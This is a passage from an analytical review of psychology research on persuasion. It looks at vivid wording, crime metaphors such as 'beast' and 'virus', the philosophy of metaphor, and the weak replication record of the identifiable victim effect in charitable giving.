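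The effect of vividness may also depend on the thoughts the images prompt. A surgeon who vividly describes sawing through a worn joint might put a patient off the operation he recommends. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1984) argued that the effect depends on how favourable the available information is. *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1986) used this idea to explain why vividness can help, hurt or do nothing. A theory that allows all three outcomes is hard to refute unless the experimenter can predict people's thoughts in advance. The meta-analysis gives the theory some support. Vividness had a larger effect on attitude in experiments where people listed more positive thoughts, and the effect was 0.41 larger for positive topics, such as a product on sale, than for negative ones, such as HIV testing.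 Neither result held for intentions, and only six experiments contributed to the finding about positive thoughts.

Vivid information may persuade people only if they think further about it. In a 1989 study, McGill and Anand told half of their participants to think carefully about what they read, and vividness had an effect only in that half. The effect was very large (d = 1.35), but the comparison involved only 30 people. However, across nine experiments, Blondé and Girandola found no relation between the total number of thoughts people listed and the effect of vividness.

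### Vivid detail that is beside the point

Smith and Shaffer thought the relevance of the vivid detail could reconcile these findings. Frey and Eagly's message about airlines argued against giving a warning, claiming that publicity would give "these foaming martyrs" what they wanted. But a listener who pictures such a person boarding her flight will probably want a warning.

In their second experiment, Smith and Shaffer reused this message and wrote another in which the threats came from "a zit-faced Bozo" making prank calls, an image that makes warnings seem less necessary. They also wrote a pallid message, and they produced each of the three in two versions, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones. One weak argument was that panicking passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. Careful readers should agree more with strong arguments than with weak ones, so the difference in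 agreement measures how well people took in the reasoning.

| Agreement with the message (1 to 9) | Pallid | Vivid and relevant | Vivid but beside the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments | 3.67 | 3.90 | 4.08 |
| Strong arguments | 5.75 | 6.49 | 5.27 |
| Gap | 2.08 | 2.59 | 1.19 |

The gap was clearly larger with relevant vivid detail than with irrelevant detail, but neither gap differed reliably from that of the pallid message. Both gaps did differ from the pallid message's among students who scored low on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy thinking. Students with high scores distinguished strong from weak arguments whatever the wording. Smith and Shaffer conclude that vividness matters mainly to people who wouldn't otherwise read carefully, but the difference between the two groups of students fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.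 Their conclusion also fits poorly with McGill and Anand's result, in which vividness affected only people who were thinking hard.

If the pattern in the table is real, relevant vivid detail helps readers tell good reasons from bad ones, which is a sign of understanding and better than mere persuasion. An experimenter who measured only average agreement could miss this effect, because the average might not change if strong arguments became more convincing and weak ones less so.

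In 2011, Guadagno, Rhoads and Sagarin drew a similar distinction between "figural" vividness, in the main point of a message, and "ground" vividness, elsewhere in the message. They expected figural vividness to persuade and ground vividness to distract. The comparison Blondé and Girandola took from their work gave an effect size of d = 0.24, with a margin of error of about 0.43.

Blondé and Girandola found no reliable difference in effect on attitude between experiments with relevant vivid detail and those with irrelevant vivid detail. Relevance added 0.09 to the effect (95 per cent confidence interval −0.21 to 0.39). This is weak evidence against the relevance hypothesis, because the interval is wide enough to include a useful advantage and one author alone decided which experiments counted as relevant. The analysis also compared separate experiments, so differences in topic and audience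 could have hidden the effect. Smith and Shaffer varied relevance within a single experiment, but the analysis included it as one result under "relevant" and so left out their comparison between relevant and irrelevant detail.

### Vivid news for investors

Nearly all these experiments asked people about matters in which they had nothing at stake. In *Who Believes the Hype?*, Hales, Kuang and Venkataraman (2011) gave participants a financial stake. They showed 72 business students a real company's accounts under a false name, along with eight analysts' forecasts, and asked them to predict its earnings growth. Accurate predictions earned more tickets in a lottery for $50. Half of the students also gained tickets if the company beat the analysts' average forecast (a long position), and the other half if it fell short (a short position).

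Before seeing the accounts, the students read five good news items about the company. In the vivid version of one item, sales "jumped" and analysts found this "very impressive". In the pallid version, sales "increased" and analysts viewed this as "positive". A second experiment, with 65 students, used bad news.

| News | Position | Growth forecast after vivid news | Growth forecast after pallid news |
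|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Long | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Good | Short | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Bad | Long | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Bad | Short | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Vivid wording affected the students who didn't want to hear the news. Hales and colleagues had predicted this from research on motivated reasoning, which suggests that people accept welcome information at face value and scrutinise unwelcome information. Students who scrutinise the news notice its wording. When asked afterwards what they remembered, 34 per cent of those who read unwelcome vivid news commented on the language, compared with 21 per cent of those who read welcome vivid news.

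The groups had only 15 to 18 students each, and Hales and colleagues mostly used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. Even by this easier criterion, the standard test of whether wording affected the two positions differently narrowly missed significance in the first experiment (p = 0.06), though it reached significance in the second (p = 0.01).

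The students' forecasts measured their beliefs rather than their preferences, which the experimenters had already fixed by assigning each student a position. The two versions also differed in content, because "very impressive" is a stronger verdict than "positive" and nobody could work out the analysts' opinion from the accounts. A student who raised her forecast after reading "very impressive" may have been responding sensibly to new evidence. The experiment shows that a few words can shift an estimate even when people have detailed figures and a reason to be accurate, but not that vividness changes what people want.

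### The average over 43 experiments

Blondé and Girandola found that vivid messages were more persuasive on average. The effect was d = 0.31 for attitude (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.43, 37 experiments) and d = 0.39 for intention (0.23 to 0.56, 23 experiments). An effect of 0.31 would raise the share of people in favour of something from 50 to about 62 per cent. Their total of 7,575 participants adds the attitude and intention samples, so it counts twice anyone who gave both measures. The experiments they list had 5,188 participants.

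A few extreme results account for much of the averages. The largest effects were 1.82 for attitude, in an experiment with 40 people, and 2.22 for intention, in a comparison of statistics with a testimonial. When Blondé and Girandola removed the outliers, the averages fell to 0.17 for attitude and 0.22 for intention. They describe the findings as unchanged because both averages remained statistically significant, but a drop of over 40 per cent matters to anyone writing a leaflet. Removing experiments with fewer than 35 people per group gave 0.22 and 0.32. They also removed every negative result, which gave 0.43 and 0.46, but that step could only raise the averages.

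The selection of experiments probably raised the averages too. Blondé and Girandola dropped 30 of 57 eligible articles because they could not get the full text or the necessary figures. They also left out experiments whose results were reported as non-significant without means and measures of spread. Non-significant results are the most likely to be reported this briefly, so this rule tends to remove more small effects than large ones.

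In their plots of effect size against precision, the small experiments fall mostly on one side of the average. They ran Egger's test, which measures whether less precise experiments have larger effects, and got p = 0.07 for attitude and 0.09 for intention. They concluded that publication bias was unlikely. That conclusion is too confident, because the test often misses real bias with so few experiments, and both results were close to significance in the direction that bias would produce.

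However, the analysis includes several unpublished manuscripts, and the four largest experiments that measured attitude, with between 220 and 445 people each, found effects between 0.26 and 0.37. A small positive effect in those experiments is unlikely to be an accident of small samples. It is less clear whether the effect would appear among non-students or outside the United States, because 35 of the 43 samples consisted of students and 34 were in the United States.

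The averages also mix vivid wording with pictures, testimonials and other methods. Five of the attitude experiments compared abstract with concrete language or messages. Besides those already described, they include an advertising experiment by Burns, Biswas and Babin (1993) and an unpublished one by Ci (2008).

| Experiment | People | Effect on attitude (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
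| Ci | 445 | 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
| Burns and colleagues | 377 | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.53 |
| Smith and Shaffer | 288 | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.57 |
| Frey and Eagly | 171 | −0.46 | −0.75 to −0.17 |
| Collins and colleagues | 33 | −0.11 | −0.78 to 0.56 |

Weighting these five by their precision gives an average of about 0.17. A calculation that allows the true effect to differ between experiments gives about 0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero. The evidence that vivid wording alone affects attitudes is therefore weaker than the headline figure of 0.31 suggests. The intention results also suggest this, since effects were smaller in experiments that compared abstract with concrete material than in the rest.

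### What a rule about wording can promise

An average effect can be positive even if the vivid version often does worse. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, examined this problem across 30 meta-analyses, which covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis compared two ways of writing a persuasive message, such as with or without humour. The median of the 30 average effects, expressed as correlations, was r = 0.10, or about d = 0.20. Vividness had the tenth-largest average, at r = 0.15. This figure uses Blondé and Girandola's data on attitudes, so it doesn't independently confirm their result.

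For each choice, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95 per cent prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study will probably fall. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty about the average. The prediction interval is roughly

average ± 2 × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the uncertainty about the average and τ is the spread of true effects from one study to another. More studies shrink SE but leave τ alone, so the interval can stay wide however much research psychologists do.

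The confidence interval for vividness is 0.09 to 0.21, and the prediction interval is −0.17 to 0.44. In terms of d, the next vivid leaflet could plausibly have an effect anywhere from −0.34 to 0.98. If true effects follow a bell curve, the pallid version would do better about one time in six. A campaigner can still write vividly as a rule, because it will help more often than it hurts, but she can't rely on it for any particular leaflet. Someone who wants to avoid influencing readers has a harder problem, because she can't correct for vivid wording by assuming it always adds a fixed amount of support when it sometimes reduces support.

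Vividness is typical in this respect, as the prediction interval included both positive and negative values for 28 of the 30 choices. One of the two exceptions was the amount of evidence. Messages with more evidence were reliably more persuasive (r = 0.23, with a prediction interval from 0.04 to 0.40). Language intensity, the use of strong words in place of mild ones, made almost no difference on average (r = 0.02). This result is relevant to vividness because phrases such as "bone-crushing" are both intense and concrete.

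Researchers usually respond to mixed results by looking for the conditions in which a technique works, as Smith and Shaffer did with relevance. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that this had helped very little. They calculated 93 average effects under one condition, such as a particular medium or type of audience, and 90 of the prediction intervals still included both positive and negative effects. When they specified two conditions, 211 of 214 intervals did. They acknowledge that researchers may not yet have tested the right conditions, and half of the 30 message choices had too few studies to test any.

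Small samples are part of the difficulty. An experiment needs about 780 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, but the median study in their review had 161. The vividness experiments that measured attitude averaged 121 people. All of them date from 2015 or earlier, before preregistration (publishing hypotheses and planned analyses in advance) became common in psychology. A preregistered comparison of vivid and pallid wording, with a thousand or more readers and several topics, would be more informative than averaging the old results again. There seems to be no such test from 2025 or 2026.

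### From ratings of one option to a preference between two

Each rating in these experiments concerns a single option. A preference depends on the difference between the ratings of two options, so vivid wording may affect preferences more or less than it affects attitudes.

Suppose patients rate both the operation and the exercises, and each prefers whichever she rates higher. A vivid text raises the average rating of the operation by d and leaves the exercises alone. If the two ratings have the same spread and a correlation of ρ across patients, the gap between them shifts by

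d / √(2(1 − ρ))

in units of its own spread. With ρ = 0 and d = 0.31, the shift is 0.22. If patients were evenly divided beforehand, about 59 per cent would now prefer the operation. With the outlier-free figure of 0.17, about 55 per cent would. If only 16 per cent preferred the operation to begin with, an effect of 0.31 would raise the share to about 22 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the text doesn't change what patients think of the exercises. A description of a quick, successful operation might make months of exercise seem dreary by comparison, which would widen the gap. A leaflet could also describe both options vividly, so that each gains support. Those gains would cancel only if they were equal. A writer has more to describe in an operation, with its theatre, surgeon and fixed date, than in daily leg raises.

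For some questions, a person's rating of one option is good evidence of which option they prefer. Students in Smith and Shaffer's study rated a policy of reporting terrorist threats to the public, and the obvious alternative was not to report them. A student who called the policy foolish probably preferred the alternative. A reader's rating of one brand of coffee is much weaker evidence of which brand they prefer.

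Experimenters could measure preferences directly. In *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, participants used a seven-point scale from "Definitely Charity A" to "Definitely Charity B" to indicate which of two charities should receive $1,000. A test of vividness could use the same scale. Half of the participants would read a vivid description of charity A and a pallid one of charity B, and the rest would read the reverse. If vivid wording changes preferences, the first group should lean further towards A than the second.

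## Metaphors and the choices they favour

A metaphor can bring to mind ways of dealing with the thing it mentions. The surgeon's rusted hinge, for example, suggests a replacement. Two equally vivid metaphors could therefore favour opposite choices.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiments on this idea, from *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. In the first experiment, one version began "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison" and the other "Crime is a virus infecting the city of Addison". Later in the report, crime was either "lurking in" or "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest was identical, including the figures, which showed that reported crimes had risen from 46,177 to more than 55,000 in three years, and murders from 330 to more than 500.

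The researchers had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast. Those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source, stop it spreading and teach people better hygiene. Those who imagined a beast wanted to capture it and kill or cage it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore expected readers of the virus report to favour social reform, such as better schools and less poverty, and readers of the beast report to favour enforcement, such as more police and harsher sentences.

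| Experiment | Answers counted | Where the word appeared | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" | Named the metaphor as influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 455 | Start of the report, with matching verbs | 74% | 56% | 3% |
| 2 | 246 | First sentence only | 71% | 54% | 7% |
| 3 | 220 | In a separate task before the report | 64% | 65% | – |
| 4 | 178 | First sentence only | 40% | 22% | 15% |
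| 5 | 172 | Last sentence only | 31% | 36% | 10% |

The first experiment used students, and the others used people recruited online. In the first three, participants wrote their own suggestions for reducing crime. In the last two, they chose one of four topics to investigate: schools, the economy, the police or prisons.

When the metaphor came at the start, it shifted people's choices by 17 or 18 percentage points, while Republicans differed from other participants by only about 8 points. The effect disappeared when the metaphor came last. It also disappeared in the third experiment, where people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report containing neither word. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor influences how people interpret whatever they read next. For example, the later reports mentioned weakened "defense systems", which might suggest an immune system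 after "virus" and a fence after "beast".

Most participants said the crime figures had influenced them most, though both groups had read the same figures. They may have wanted to seem objective, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, also tested whether people remembered the metaphor, and replaced the open question with a list of policies. Among 939 participants, 42 per cent of those who read "beast" ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 31 per cent of those who read "virus". About half of those who took the memory test couldn't recall the metaphor, but their choices fitted it about as often as other people's did (56 and 54 per cent). The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on remembering the metaphor, although people may have noticed it while reading.

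The questions in these experiments were mostly about means, namely what would reduce crime. Someone who switches from favouring prisons to favouring schools may therefore have changed only her belief about what works, even though the reports contained no evidence about what causes crime in Addison.

### Adding a version without a metaphor

The gap between the two groups doesn't show which metaphor influenced people. "Beast" could have raised support for enforcement, "virus" could have lowered it, or both could have moved it in the same direction by different amounts. The third experiment of 2011 offers a hint. Its report contained neither metaphor, and 64 per cent of participants favoured enforcement, between the 71 and 54 per cent in the second experiment. But these participants were a separate sample and had just been thinking about beasts or viruses.

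Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, made the comparison directly by adding a version that began "Crime is a problem". They ran one experiment in Dutch, about the real city of Almere, and three in the United States. Participants ranked five policies:

- more street patrols;
- longer prison sentences;
- education reform and after-school programmes;
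- welfare programmes and jobs;
- neighbourhood watch and community outreach.

Four experiments followed up Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2013 study by testing whether calling crime a "beast" or a "virus" changes which policies people prefer. Patrols, prison and neighbourhood watch were classed as enforcement, as in the 2013 study, and each participant's score was the number of enforcement policies among her top two. None of the experiments found a reliable effect of the metaphor. In the largest, with 1,026 people, the average score was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

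In two of the experiments, participants also gave a ranking before they read the report. They favoured enforcement more after reading either version. Steen and colleagues suggest that reading about crime has this effect by itself. But the first question was about crime in the country's top ten cities and the second was about the city in the report, so some of the change may come from the different question.

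In their reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, argued that neighbourhood watch was in the wrong category. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, 35 people had given it an average of 59 for the earlier study. In 2014, 242 people gave it an average of 37. The researchers combined a new experiment of their own with the closest comparison in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, for a total of 876 people. The frequencies they report give these shares for enforcement:

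| Neighbourhood watch counts as | "Beast" | "Virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 54% | 61% |
| Reform | 34% | 30% |

The direction of the effect depends on how one classifies a single policy. The new ratings are a good reason to reclassify it, but the resulting gap is about 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6. Thibodeau and Boroditsky did find a significant effect with a statistical model that adjusted for characteristics such as age and politics and allowed the metaphor to affect men and women differently. In that model the estimated effect is almost entirely among women, whereas in 2011 they had found that the metaphor influenced men and women equally.

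In another experiment, they offered 521 participants only two options, patrols and education reform. Patrols were chosen by 61 per cent of those who read "beast" and 53 per cent of those who read "virus", a gap with a margin of error of 8 to 9 points. Their significant result (p = 0.04) comes from testing whether the share of choices that fitted the metaphor, 54.4 per cent, was above 50 per cent, which is a less direct test than comparing the two groups.

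A German version of the first experiment is similarly inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, found more support for enforcement after the "beast" metaphor among 115 students and graduates. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test that excluded the quarter of answers mixing enforcement and reform equally. When they counted those answers as the original study had, the difference was not significant.

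These results suggest that a single word shifts choices by much less than 17 points, at least when people choose from a list. The effect might be larger when people have to think of a solution themselves, because a metaphor could bring some solutions to mind and not others. Steen and colleagues tested only lists, so their results don't rule this out.

### Whether the literal version is neutral

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected to using "problem" as a neutral baseline. They asked 248 people to rate four ways of completing "Crime is a … ravaging the city".

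| Wording | How severe crime seems (0–100) | How metaphorical (0–100) | How conventional (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beast | 80 | 89 | 33 |
| Virus | 78 | 87 | 40 |
| Problem | 58 | 22 | 88 |
| Horrific problem | 81 | 29 | 73 |

"Problem" makes crime seem less severe than either metaphor does. A difference in responses to "problem" and "beast" could therefore come from severity rather than metaphor. "Horrific problem" matches the metaphors on severity but is a much more ordinary phrase.

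A better match would still leave the other difficulty that Thibodeau and Boroditsky raise, which is that no outside standard identifies one wording as neutral. If "problem" and "beast" produced the same answers, their effects would be equal but not necessarily zero. Measuring a presentation effect always means comparing two descriptions, even if one is literal, because nobody can have a preference about Addison's crime policy before hearing some description of Addison.

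The answers don't provide a neutral point either. Steen and colleagues expected people who read "problem" to favour enforcement and reform equally. But three of their five policies counted as enforcement, so someone picking two at random would choose 1.2 enforcement policies on average. If neighbourhood watch were counted as reform, the average would be 0.8.

A journalist deciding whether to write "beast" or "problem" can still use the literal version to find out what difference her choice makes. But she can't use it to show that literal wording leaves readers' preferences unchanged, and anyone defending literal wording as a neutral standard would need to show that.

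### Metaphorical and literal messages on average

Other research compares metaphorical messages with literal ones across many topics. Sopory and Dillard's *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002) found an average effect on attitudes of r = 0.07 (about d = 0.14). A later meta-analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found r = 0.09 (about d = 0.18).

Sopory and Dillard estimated a much larger effect, r = 0.42, for a single new metaphor early in a message on a familiar subject. This estimate needs testing in new experiments, because specifying the conditions has seldom made the effects of message design more predictable. Sopory and Dillard's results best supported the theory that metaphors help people organise the arguments in a message, which fits the finding that "beast" and "virus" mattered only at the start of the crime report. Metaphors had almost no effect on how competent or trustworthy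 the speaker seemed, so admiration for the speaker is unlikely to explain why metaphors persuade.

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies of political messages with 34,783 participants. Overall, metaphorical messages were slightly more persuasive than non-metaphorical ones (d = 0.11, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). For metaphorical words, the effect was only 0.04, which would raise support for a policy from 50 to less than 52 per cent.

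The other studies in the analysis used what Brugman and colleagues call metaphorical concepts, and their average effect was 0.22. One example is news coverage that treats an election as a game by focusing on who is ahead, even if the reporter never writes "race" or "neck and neck". But articles about the polls report different facts from articles about the candidates' policies, so the larger figure may reflect what the articles covered more than any metaphor.

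There are some signs of publication bias. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects (Egger's test, p < 0.001). Studies in journals had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). But only one study was estimated to be missing, and adding it left the overall average at 0.11. The distribution of significant results gave no sign that researchers had reanalysed their data until an effect appeared.

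These averages don't directly measure the gap between "beast" and "virus". Brugman and colleagues excluded the 2011 crime experiments because they had no literal version. Two metaphors that push readers in opposite directions could differ more from each other than from a literal text, but if each differed from the literal text by 0.04, the gap between them would be only 0.08, or about 3 percentage points.

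Metaphorical words had more influence on beliefs (d = 0.27), such as who is to blame for a problem, than on attitudes (d = 0.03). Only 16 studies measured beliefs, and the confidence interval for the effect on beliefs runs from 0.06 to 0.48. If the difference is real, metaphors change how people understand a situation more than how they evaluate it.

### How a metaphor can favour an option without a false claim

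A reader who sees crime called a beast knows this isn't literal, but she may still reason about crime as she would about a beast. Removing a beast ends the harm it causes, so by analogy removing criminals ends crime. This holds only if new offenders don't replace those in prison. The report about Addison doesn't state that assumption, and the reader may never put it into words, so she has no occasion to ask whether it is true.

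The philosopher Elisabeth Camp's account of metaphor explains how a metaphor could influence people's choices. She calls a person's intuitive, overall way of thinking about something a characterisation. It includes which features stand out and which seem to explain the others. For example, two people might agree on all the facts about a colleague, but one thinks of her mainly as ambitious and the other as conscientious, and each explains her long hours accordingly. Metaphors lead people to reorganise their characterisation of one thing to match their characterisation of another. When crime is described as a beast, violent repeat offenders become more prominent and unemployment less so.

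A change of emphasis is enough to reverse a preference. Suppose a voter gives enforcement 8 out of 10 for stopping current offenders and 3 for preventing new ones, and gives reform 3 and 7. If w is the weight she puts on stopping current offenders, then

U(enforcement) = 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w,

U(reform) = 3w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 4w.

She prefers enforcement whenever w is above 4/9. If "beast" leads her to put w at 0.6, enforcement scores 6.0 and reform 4.6. If "virus" leads her to put it at 0.3, reform scores 5.8 and enforcement 4.5. Her view of how well each policy does each job stays the same. The weight might reflect how much of the city's crime she thinks current offenders will commit, in which case the metaphor changed a belief, or how much she cares about stopping them, in which case it changed what she wants. The crime experiments can't distinguish these cases.

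Donald Davidson argued in a 1978 essay, "What Metaphors Mean", that a metaphor means only what its words literally mean. On this view, "Crime is a beast" is false and has no second, metaphorical meaning that could be true. A good metaphor makes people notice things, but Davidson thought a joke or even a bump on the head could do that too, without stating what those things are. He also pointed out that people can't list everything a rich metaphor brings to mind, which would be surprising if the metaphor had a definite hidden message.

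Camp agrees that the perspective behind a metaphor can be hard to put into words, but she holds that speakers also use metaphors to make claims. If a mayor calls crime a virus and a councillor replies, "No, it's three gangs," the councillor is disputing a claim about how crime spreads. Davidson could answer that this claim isn't part of what the mayor's sentence means. Camp can accept this, because she distinguishes what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. That distinction seems right, since it would otherwise be hard to explain what the councillor was denying.

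The dispute affects which descriptions count as true. If Davidson is right, "crime is a virus" doesn't belong in D, the set of true descriptions, but "crime is like a virus" does, because everything is like everything else in some respect. Christmann and Göhring tested both forms and found no overall difference in the policies people suggested, though their groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. A rule allowing only literally true sentences would therefore exclude the metaphor but admit a comparison that may have much the same influence.

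A metaphor is better judged by whether the features it emphasises explain the situation. "Beast" is apt if a few people commit most of the crime and nobody replaces them, and "virus" is apt if crime spreads through personal contact. Thibodeau and Boroditsky describe a programme in Chicago, run by an epidemiologist, that tries to stop violence passing from person to person as if it were a disease. They also recount a case in which a man raped 11 girls over 15 months while the police withheld information to trap him. The criminologist George Kelling argued that sharing the information could have prevented some of the attacks, and that the police were too committed to the idea of a hunt to warn the public. The rapist was a predator, but thinking of him only as something to catch obscured the need to protect potential victims.

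If the knee patient's surgeon had instead compared her knee to a door sagging on loose screws, exercises to strengthen the surrounding muscles would have seemed the obvious repair. Whether either comparison is apt depends on the state of her joint and how well each treatment works, and the surgeon can give her figures for both.

### Whether a description can be fully literal

In half of their reports, Steen and colleagues tried to remove every metaphor that might support "beast" or "virus". They replaced "succumbed to crime" with "crime has increased at an alarming rate", and the city's need to "regain its strength" with a need to "improve its policies". The new wording is more literal, but it also implies that the city's policies are at fault. It still contains the phrase "risks of decline", which is a metaphor of downward movement.

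Metaphors are so common that they are hard to avoid. Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite estimates that they make up 10 to 20 per cent of natural discourse, though such a count depends on how metaphor is defined. Brugman and colleagues classed a frame as metaphorical if its name has a more concrete basic meaning than the subject it describes. A political "view" is a metaphor under this definition, because one can also have a view of a mountain.

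"Tax burden" is also a metaphor, since a burden was originally a heavy load. Economists use the phrase as a technical term for the amount of tax people pay, often as a share of income. Many speakers probably never think of a load when they use it, so one might call it a dead metaphor. Davidson thought such phrases had acquired a new literal meaning. His example was "burned up", which once suggested smoke coming out of someone's ears and now means "very angry".

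"Tax burden" may not be an entirely dead metaphor, since people still speak of shouldering, easing and lifting the burden, as they would a real load. Anyone carrying a load is better off if it gets lighter, so the phrase makes a tax cut sound like a kindness. The linguist George Lakoff similarly argues that "tax relief" presents tax as an affliction. "Tax contribution" has the opposite bias, because contributing to something is usually admirable.

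A more literal alternative would be "households pay 35 per cent of their income in tax". This avoids the image of a load, but it omits what the tax pays for, and a reader who learned that it covered her medical care might feel differently about the figure. Labels that are not obvious metaphors can also affect support for a policy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite an experiment by Hardisty, Johnson and Weber in which Republicans were much more likely to support a carbon-reduction programme when its charge was called an "offset" instead of a "tax", while Democrats supported it under either name.

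It may be possible to describe simple facts, such as how many crimes the police recorded, in completely literal terms. But removing every dead metaphor from a description of the economy would leave few ordinary words. Most of these metaphors are probably harmless. Saying that crime has "risen" describes a number as if it had height, but that image doesn't give people a reason to prefer prisons to schools. Calling taxes a "burden" in a debate about cutting them is different because the image suggests that they should be cut.

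## Individual stories, pictures and video

A story about one person can favour an option even if every sentence is literal and true, because the writer has chosen whose story to tell. Photographers and film-makers similarly choose whom to show, and when.

### One child or millions

In 1987 the public gave more than $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well near her home in Texas. People seldom give on that scale in response to statistics about children who die in road accidents. Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for people giving more to help one specific person than a large number of people they know only as a statistic.

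In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested the effect with real money. They paid people around a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of it to Save the Children. One letter listed facts about hunger in Africa, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi and a 42 per cent drop in maize production in Zambia. The other had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and a statement that any donation would go to her.

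The first experiment had 121 participants, half of whom first read a short lesson about the effect. The third had 159, and one group received Rokia's letter with the statistics added.

| Letter | Average gift, experiment 1 | Experiment 1, after the lesson | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 | $1.14 |
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 | $2.38 |
| Rokia and the statistics | – | – | $1.43 |

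Without the lesson, Rokia's letter raised more than twice as much as the statistics (roughly d = 0.9), though each group had only about 30 people. The lesson halved donations to Rokia and barely affected donations after the statistics. Small and colleagues think that people give to an individual out of sympathy, and that deliberate thought weakens this sympathy without creating any for the millions of people the statistics describe. In their fourth experiment, people who had just solved arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who had just described their feelings about words such as "baby".

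The evidence about sympathy is weaker. People in the first experiment rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and the ratings did not differ reliably between the two letters. Feelings predicted donations better among those who read about Rokia without the lesson (r = 0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39), but with groups of 30, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

The letter about Rokia also included a promise that a gift would change her life for the better, while the statistics gave no idea of what a gift would achieve. Someone with $5 might reasonably think it would do more for one girl than for the 11 million Ethiopians who needed food. The money went to Save the Children, so the promise that it would go to Rokia was at best loosely true.

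Small and Loewenstein had come closer to holding the facts constant in 2003. They asked people to help Habitat for Humanity build a house for a needy family, telling some that the charity had already selected the family and others that it would do so later. Nobody learned which family it was. People gave more when the charity had already made its choice.

### Whether the effect replicates

Recent evidence doesn't support the effect's reputation as "one of the most robust findings in moral psychology and behavioral economics", as Raiyan (2026) describes it in *Narrative over Numbers*, a study of language models.

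FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiments with Rokia, by Maier and colleagues, and classes it as failed. In their preregistered study, Maier and colleagues found that whether people read about one child or about statistics explained 0.0 per cent of the variation in giving (95 per cent confidence interval up to 0.3 per cent). That upper limit corresponds to about d = 0.11, far below the original difference.

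A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects had already found an average effect of r = 0.05 (about d = 0.10), and its largest study, with 12,802 people, found 0.004. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data to correct for publication bias, the average fell to 0.002. The 2016 analysis suggested that the effect is more reliable when an appeal for money shows a photograph of a poor child who bears little blame for her situation. Rokia's letter closely fits this description, so the failed replication is evidence against the effect even under these conditions.

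Another preregistered replication tested the claim that a single named child attracts more help than a group. Its 1,835 American participants read about either one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details made a reliable difference. Many people offered the full $5, which could have hidden a small effect. Participants offered slightly less when the children were Russian, so identifying someone can also reduce the help that person gets.

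*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) reports several experiments in which a child's picture produced stronger emotions but did not make people more willing to donate. In another of its experiments, some people read a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer, and others read a description of a hospital's work. The letter moved people more, but those who read it were willing to give less.

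Some researchers still find the effect under particular conditions. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people gave more to identified victims when in a negative mood, but not when in a positive one. Mood might explain some of the conflicting results, though fundraisers could hardly use this because they don't know their readers' moods. According to UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, a review found that the effect also failed in field experiments, which can measure actual donations.

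The best estimate is therefore that replacing statistics with one named person makes almost no difference to donations on average. This does not settle whether stories affect other decisions, particularly those that readers make for themselves after learning about someone who has already faced the same choice.

### When stories persuade more than statistics

*When and why do people act on flawed science?* describes a 1977 study in which Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett gave students information about courses they could take. Recommendations from a handful of other students influenced their choices, but average ratings from hundreds of students did not. If individual ratings vary equally in both groups, an average from 200 students is about six times as precise as one from 5. A student who wanted to predict how much she would enjoy a course had good reason to prefer the larger group's average,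 unless she knew that the five shared her tastes.

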